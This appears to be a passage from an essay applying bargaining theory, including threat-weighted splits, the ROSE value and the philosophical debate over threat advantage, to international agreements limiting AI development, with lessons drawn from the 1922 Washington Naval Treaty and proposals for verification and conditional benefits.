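This is the ordinary formula when w is 1 and an equal division when w is 0. In the earlier contest model, each unit of spending on threat capacity improves a party's terms w times as much as before, so each party spends wθS/4. If the total gains are 100 and a fight would destroy a fifth of them, each party spends 20w.

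| w | Spending by each party | Payoff after spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

The outcome in the last row is the best for both parties, but it is unstable. If party 1 spends a tiny amount on arms while party 2 has none, party 1 is certain to win a fight. Its fallback rises to 80, but the rule still gives it 50, so it can refuse to settle. A rule that ignores threats therefore needs something else to keep it stable.

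If a fight would destroy more than half of the total gains, even a party certain to win would prefer the 50 it gets under the rule. Party 1 would also have less reason to arm and refuse the rule if both sides already had some ordinary capability, because the jump to 80 assumes that party 2 is completely defenceless. Suppose each side's existing engineers and security staff were worth as much in a conflict as 5 of spending. If party 1 armed and refused, it could do no better than spend 10 and expect 60 from the fight, which leaves it with 50, the same as under the rule.

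Giving threats a little weight can also stabilise the rule. When the weight w is 0.25, each party spends 5 and has 45 left. A party that instead spent 15 and fought could expect to get 60, which would also leave it with 45, so it has no reason to break the rule. At any higher w, it would do worse by fighting than by following the rule.

But this works only if refusing leads to a fight. When w is 0.5, a party could spend about 18, reject the rule and demand the ordinary Nash split of about 62/38. It would have 43 left instead of 40. The other party would get only about 28 from a fight, so it would be tempted to accept 38. If refusing always led to the ordinary split, every rule with w below 1 would break down this way.

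A party could resist unfair demands by sometimes refusing them. Suppose party 1 demands 60 when the rule gives it 50. If party 1's fallback is 0, party 2 can make the demand unprofitable by accepting it slightly less than five times in six. If the fallback is 40, party 2 must accept less than half the time. If the fallback is above 50, party 1 does better by demanding 60 than by following the rule, even if party 2 always refuses.

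Repeated dealings can also help sustain a rule that gives threats less weight. Suppose the parties divide a new 100 every year, and a single breach would permanently restore the full weight of threats. A party that broke the equal division would gain up to 30 once and lose 20 in every later year. If a payoff loses 10 percent of its value with each year of waiting, those losses are worth 180 today. The prospect of losing that much would deter a breach over export fees, but not one that gave a state a permanent lead in AI, because that state would no longer need its rival's cooperation.

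### Should threats count at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether a fair division should give any weight to threats. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) proposed a division that does. His example is a dispute between two neighbours, Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. Matthew has the threat advantage because he prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke has the opposite preference. Braithwaite gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

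Nash's solution depends heavily on the baseline. With the payoffs listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would give Matthew about 40 of the 43 evenings if both would play whenever they failed to agree, and about 30 if both would stay silent.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects that Matthew's tolerance of noise has nothing to do with fairness. If Matthew played the drums and did not care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's method would let Matthew play as often as he liked. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". People adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning, and a principle that rewards the power to intimidate defeats that purpose. For Rawls, a bargaining theory can define fairness only if it has a morally acceptable starting point.

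In a later passage that Otsuka quotes, Rawls also excludes advantages that come from political power, wealth or natural talent. Applying this standard to AI would mean disregarding a country's chip industry as well as its cyberweapons. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a single society, and governments that share no such institutions may not accept the same standard.

The economist James Buchanan starts from what people could do to each other. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, he allows that people may start out unequal and expects this to affect the rights they agree on. Some may live partly by taking what others produce, and they will accept a contract that forbids this only if it leaves them at least as well off.

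In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier rejects both Buchanan's starting point for bargaining and Harsanyi's, which is the threat point itself. He rules out any advantage that a person gained by making someone else worse off. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* that people in Gauthier's theory already have rights when they start to bargain, whereas in Buchanan's they get their rights from the contract.

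The table applies these views to two states with total gains of 100. The fallbacks are invented, and the first three rows use the ordinary formula.

| Starting point | Fallbacks | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Each state carries out its most effective threat (Harsanyi) | 20 and −20 | 70/30 |
| Each does its best for itself, including by theft (Buchanan) | 35 and 5 | 65/35 |
| Each does its best without harming the other (Gauthier) | 30 and 20 | 55/45 |
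| Equal division (Rawls) | Not counted | 50/50 |

Gauthier argues that it would be irrational to keep a bargain whose terms reflect past predation. Once the predation has stopped, resuming it would benefit nobody, so the threat to resume it is not credible. Keeping those terms would also encourage others to prey on people before bargaining with them. This argument is weaker between states, which usually keep their cyberweapons after signing an agreement and might well benefit from using them again.

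Buchanan is right that a party will reject terms worse than it could get by force, but that doesn't mean force should improve terms the party would already accept. In the table, party 1 would accept Gauthier's 55 because theft would bring it only 35. It would refuse 55 if theft would bring it 60. A rule could treat what a party could get by theft as a floor, as Ray and Vohra treat threats by coalitions. Party 1 would then get 60 if theft would bring it 60, but still only 55 if theft would bring it 35.

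Even with Gauthier's starting point, the parties would still have a reason to race. Party 1 could no longer improve its terms by lowering party 2's fallback, but it could build better AI to raise its own fallback from 30 to 40, which would raise its share from 55 to 60.

### The ROSE value

The coco value gives threats full weight because it depends on a contest over relative advantage. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, part of a series of forum posts on bargaining, examines this problem. The series later proposes the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which replaces that contest with one in which each party pursues only its own payoff.

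In the simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. The second party pays the first just enough to get it to choose the action with the largest total payoff instead of the one it would choose for itself. In Kalai and Kalai's sprinkler example, the owner would water the lawn anyway, so the neighbour pays nothing and gets the full benefit of 5, whereas under the coco value the neighbour pays 2.

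When both parties can act, the ROSE value considers what would happen if each of them moved first. The first mover commits to an action, expects the other to do whatever is best for itself, and pays it just enough to do what is best for the two together. Let e1 be the most that party 1 could get in this way, and e2 the most that party 2 could get. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan, gives the first mover what it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. Averaging over the two orders gives party 1

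(S + e1 − e2)/2.

This is the ordinary formula with e1 and e2 in place of the fallbacks.

Suppose two states can each share their technology with the other. Sharing would lower a state's own payoff by 10 and raise the other's by 60, so the total gains are 100 if both share. State 1 can also attack state 2's networks, which would lower state 1's own payoff by 5. The table shows how different attacks would affect the split of the gains.

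| What state 1 can threaten | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| An attack that costs state 2 25, whatever state 2 does | 60/40 | 50/50 |
| The same attack, but only if state 2 refuses to share | 60/40 | 55/45 |
| Either kind of attack, costing state 2 250 | 172.5/−72.5 | 55/45 |

An unconditional attack doesn't help state 1 under the ROSE value. State 2 would accept a payoff 25 lower, but the total would also be 25 lower, so state 1 could extract no more than before, and the attack itself would lower its payoff.

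State 1 does gain from a conditional threat. If it commits to attack unless state 2 shares its technology for nothing, state 2 does better to share and lose 10 than to refuse and lose 25. When state 1 moves first, it can get 60 instead of 50, which raises its average to 55. Making the attack ten times as harmful would not increase state 1's gain, because state 2 has no more technology to give. The ROSE value therefore limits the reward for threats without removing it. If both states could make such threats, the split would return to 50/50.

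The ROSE value can also leave producers with very little. A baker who has already made a loaf and has no other use for it would lose nothing by giving it away, so the ROSE value gives him almost nothing for it. To get more, he would have to agree on a price before baking. An AI company that had already trained a model for one customer would face the same problem if it could only hand the model over or withhold it. A rule that gave no weight to this kind of leverage could discourage useful investment as well as threats.

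When the parties can't pay each other, there can be several ROSE outcomes, and the parties would still have to bargain over which one to choose.

### Telling threats from ordinary self-interest

Any rule of this kind has to separate what a party would do for its own benefit from what it would do only for leverage. A simple rule would base the fallbacks on what each state would do if it cared only about its own payoff, and split the remaining gains equally. In the last example, state 1 loses 5 by attacking, so the attack wouldn't count and the split would be 50/50.

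Now suppose that state 1 could also steal research worth 6 during the attack. It would gain 1 overall from attacking, so it would attack for its own benefit. The fallbacks would become 1 and −25, and the split would change to 63/37. A state could therefore increase its share by 13 by making a harmful action barely profitable.

The ROSE value avoids this jump. It gives 51 to state 1, which compensates it for the 1 it forgoes by not attacking. But this works only if both sides know how much state 1 would actually gain by attacking. If state 1 could persuade state 2 that an attack would bring it a net gain of 20, the ROSE value would give it 70, more than the 63 it would get under the coco value by threatening to attack without exaggerating its gain.

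Export controls are hard to judge for this reason. If an American chip control really protects American security, it is reasonable for China to compensate the United States for lifting it. But a government that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the same is true of Chinese mineral controls. The other side often can't check these claims because they may rest on secret intelligence.

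A government could also give itself a real interest in keeping a harmful policy. If a chip ban helped domestic companies grow, they might lobby to keep it, and officials could then truthfully say that they would lose something by lifting it. Judging governments by what they did before the talks, rather than what they say they want, would make exaggeration harder. But it would also reward a state for imposing controls early, before anyone could call them a bargaining tactic.

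## Limits, verification and exit terms

The parties can negotiate over the threats themselves instead of agreeing to give them less weight. A settlement can limit the parties' capacity to make threats, make that capacity visible, or offer benefits that stop if a party increases it.

The contest model shows how each of these works. In the earlier example, a fight would destroy a fifth of the total gains of 100, and each party spent 20 on threat capacity.

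| | Spending | Fallbacks | Split | Payoffs after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 20 and 20 | 40 and 40 | 50/50 | 30 and 30 |
| Equal limits | 5 and 5 | 40 and 40 | 50/50 | 45 and 45 |
| Unequal limits | 5 and 3 | 50 and 30 | 60/40 | 55 and 37 |
| Party 1 secretly exceeds an equal limit | 15 and 5 | 60 and 20 | 70/30 | 55 and 25 |

Equal spending limits don't change the fallbacks, because the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of spending. The parties get the same terms for less money. Unequal limits fix a different ratio and so settle the split in advance. Even the party with the lower limit gets 37, compared with 30 in an unlimited race.

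Limits also create a temptation to cheat, since party 1 can gain 10 by secretly spending 15. If party 2 noticed in time to match that spending, party 1 would end up with only 35, so cheating is unprofitable if the chance of timely discovery is above 50 percent. Inspections stop a dishonest party from gaining an advantage, without changing the fallbacks of two honest parties.

A conditional benefit gives party 1 more to lose by building. Party 1 has to reveal its extra capacity to use it in bargaining, so the prospect of losing a benefit worth more than 10 at that point would deter even a perfectly hidden build-up.

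### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a naval race. American plans would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships. In 1920 Japan authorised a programme for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and in 1921 Britain planned four of each, with four more battleships to follow.

On November 12, 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and build no more for ten years. Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the ships' total tonnage at 1,878,043. The plan would have left the United States with 18 capital ships, Britain with 22 and Japan with 10. The United States offered to give up 15 old ships and 15 new ones, on which it had already spent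 $330 million.

The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The ratio for the first three was 5:5:3. Countries had to make most surplus ships unusable within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. They also had to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how big it would be. The treaty is reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

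Japanese naval doctrine called for 70 percent of American strength, but the Washington Naval Treaty allowed only 60 percent. The head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because he expected Japan to do worse in a race against American industry. In return, the treaty banned new American and British fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made Japan stronger in its own region than the ratio suggests.

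Hughes wanted the treaty to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships, but Britain and France objected. The treaty instead limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size.

In the contest model, this kind of substitution can eliminate much of the gain from limits. Suppose both parties limit battleship spending to 5 but can also buy cruisers, which add half as much strength per unit of spending. Each then spends another 10 on cruisers and is left with 35, compared with 30 without limits and 45 if the limits covered everything. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could have the same weakness. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under such a limit.

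In 1930 another treaty, signed in London, limited smaller warships too. It also extended the pause in building capital ships through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. But at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 may have succeeded partly because it limited ships that governments did not want to pay for. Congress had already opposed the American expansion plan, and Britain was cutting its budget. Battleships were also hard to hide because they were large and slow to build. Data centres are large too, but a government could hide a research programme much more easily than a battleship.

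### What each side holds when an agreement ends

What each side holds when an agreement ends determines its fallback in the next negotiation. A country that scrapped a battleship under a naval treaty could not get it back when the treaty expired, but a country that pauses AI development keeps its chips and researchers and may add to them during the pause.

Two states with fallbacks of 20 each might agree to a five-year pause and split gains of 100 equally. If state 1 bought far more chips during the pause, its fallback might be 40 when the agreement expired, and the next split would be 60/40. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, state 2's loss of 10 in five years is equivalent to a loss of about 6 today. If state 2 expected this, it would ask for about 6 more in the first deal or for a limit on chip purchases.

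Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, examines how an agreement to limit AI should end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out criteria for ending the agreement once it had served its purpose. Most of their exit terms deal with countries that want to leave early. Several arms treaties allow this after "extraordinary events", a phrase that has caused disputes. For example, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members don't recognise the withdrawal.

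Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause an accident.

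Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

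The weak point of this plan is the negotiation at the end of year five. If extending the limits requires everyone's consent, failure to agree leads to an unrestricted race, and a state that expects to win that race can hold out for very loose conditions. If the limits instead stayed in force until the members agreed on conditions, states that wanted to keep the limits would have the advantage. That might be safer, but a state that expected to be ahead in five years would be less willing to sign.

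### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a pause can become less stable even if neither side cheats. In its example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarted its programme at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it restarted two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have many more chips.

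The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a breach and respond. In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 from keeping the pause and 1 from an open race. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the rival does. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent. As the time to respond shrinks, the states have to monitor each other more intensively to keep the chance of discovery that high.

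| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each state | Gain over racing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the states gain by cooperating. Halving its cost would delay that point to 31.8 months, close to the end of the planned three-year pause, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. If both states also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the pause would be worth more to them and could last 25.5 months.

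Near-equal rivals have more difficulty reaching an agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. Two states with equal capability could agree only if a state that cheated needed a fairly long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If that lead had to be 12 months' worth of progress, the agreement could last 12.4 months.

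Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The model assumes that inspections never raise false alarms and that revealing information to inspectors doesn't make a state less secure. It also counts being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpassed the best human experts.

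The results also change if governments think a race is very dangerous. The scenario on which Gan bases the model implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement could then last only until month 10.4.

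The model treats the growth of computing power as given, but a treaty could limit it. If both states also stopped adding chips, growth in computing power would no longer shorten the time to respond. The Washington treaty similarly stopped the construction of new ships as well as reducing existing fleets.

### Which kind of agreement gives a cheat the least advantage

AI chips might help to verify an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose adding a secure processor to the chips, in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to other countries how the chip had been used, or block computations that the agreement prohibited.

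In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states. If one breaks it, both race. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is c and the state that cheats first has a chance p of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating is unattractive as long as

W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

With W, the value of winning, at 1.5 and c at 10 percent, a state would need at least a 74 percent chance of winning before it cheated. If W were 2, 56 percent would be enough. The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it gives defeat by a rival the same value as a catastrophe, 0. If defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

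Aarne and Petrie conclude that cheating would probably give a state less of an advantage under an agreement based on verification alone than under one enforced by the chips themselves. Under verification alone, a state that detected cheating could immediately use its own chips without restriction, so the cheater's chance of winning would stay close to 50 percent. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rival's chips were still blocked.

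If an agreement that relies on verification collapsed, both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast and dangerous race. Built-in rules would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few hours, but Aarne and Petrie think such a quick advantage is currently implausible.

Built-in rules could also create a new kind of threat. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that stop working unless the major powers regularly approve an update. If one power refused, everyone's chips would shut down, so a state that depended less on AI could demand concessions. They suggest letting some of the powers extend the existing rules during a dispute, so that the fallback would be the previous agreement instead of a shutdown.

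Neither design removes the reward for being ahead before the agreement starts. With the payoffs above, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would value the race at 1.08, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie note that the follower could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join.

### Benefits that depend on restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement in which the United States and its allies would use their control of the chip supply chain to reward restraint. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits of AI and keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and might include cash, subsidised access to models or computing power for running them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced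 chips and models.

For a state considering whether to join, exclusion works like the export controls discussed earlier. If losing access to chips would hurt the state more than it hurt the coalition, the coalition could offer it less for joining. The threat of exclusion therefore makes restraint easier to secure, partly by leaving the states that agree to it with less.

O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips or copies of models, then leave the agreement and keep them. Online access to models would avoid this problem because the provider could withdraw it after a breach. But the provider could also withdraw access to win an unrelated dispute. The earlier proposal to share older technology avoids that risk by keeping the follower able to rejoin the race, but the follower could also keep the technology if it left the agreement.

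One compromise would be to deliver lasting benefits in small instalments, so that neither side ever had much to gain by breaking the agreement. This might work for money and medical technology, but it would be less reliable if one state expected AI to give it a decisive advantage.

### Rewarding those who build first

If states expect concessions in return for giving up threat capacity, they have a reason to build some first. The Washington conference shows how this could happen. In his opening address, printed in Harding and Hughes' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes said that the limits should reflect each navy's existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. According to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, some of the ships that the United States offered to scrap were 60 to 80 percent complete. Even unfinished, they helped justify an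 American limit equal to Britain's. There is little sign that the United States built them for this purpose, since its building programme dated from 1916, but a government that studied the episode might build threat capacity in order to trade it away.

In the contest model, this incentive can cancel out everything a treaty saves. Suppose the parties divide 100 every year, their threat capacity wears out each year, and each spends 20 a year on it forever. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that spending has a present value of 200 for each party. If both know that a treaty will soon fix their shares permanently, in proportion to their threat capacity at signing, each would spend 200 before signing, because building more would improve its terms in every future year. If the treaty took them by surprise after a single year's spending of 20, each would save 180.

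A possible remedy is to base the limits on what each side had at a date before the talks, ideally before anyone expected them. The Washington treaty did something similar for aircraft carriers by letting countries replace any carrier that existed or was under construction on November 12, 1921, the day the conference opened, regardless of its age. The cutoff date gave them no reason to start another carrier in the three months before they signed.

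Even so, countries may argue about what they had on the chosen date. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which donations from schoolchildren had partly paid for. In return, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones.

A baseline date also can't remove the advantage of a party that has already built too much. In the contest example, suppose both parties had threat capacity of 5 on the baseline date, so the treaty offers a 50/50 split. If party 1 has since increased its capacity to 8, it would expect about 49 from a fight and accept the offer. If it has reached 10, it would expect 53 and refuse. The date therefore has to be recent enough to reflect the parties' real strength, but early enough to precede any building for the talks.

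For AI, chip makers' sales records could help establish how much computing power each country had on a past date, but they would provide little evidence of secret research or stolen models. An agreement could also pay states that had never built dangerous systems. O'Keefe's proposal would do this by directing benefits especially to poorer countries. A state would then not need to start a programme to qualify, though it might still start one if it expected a better offer.
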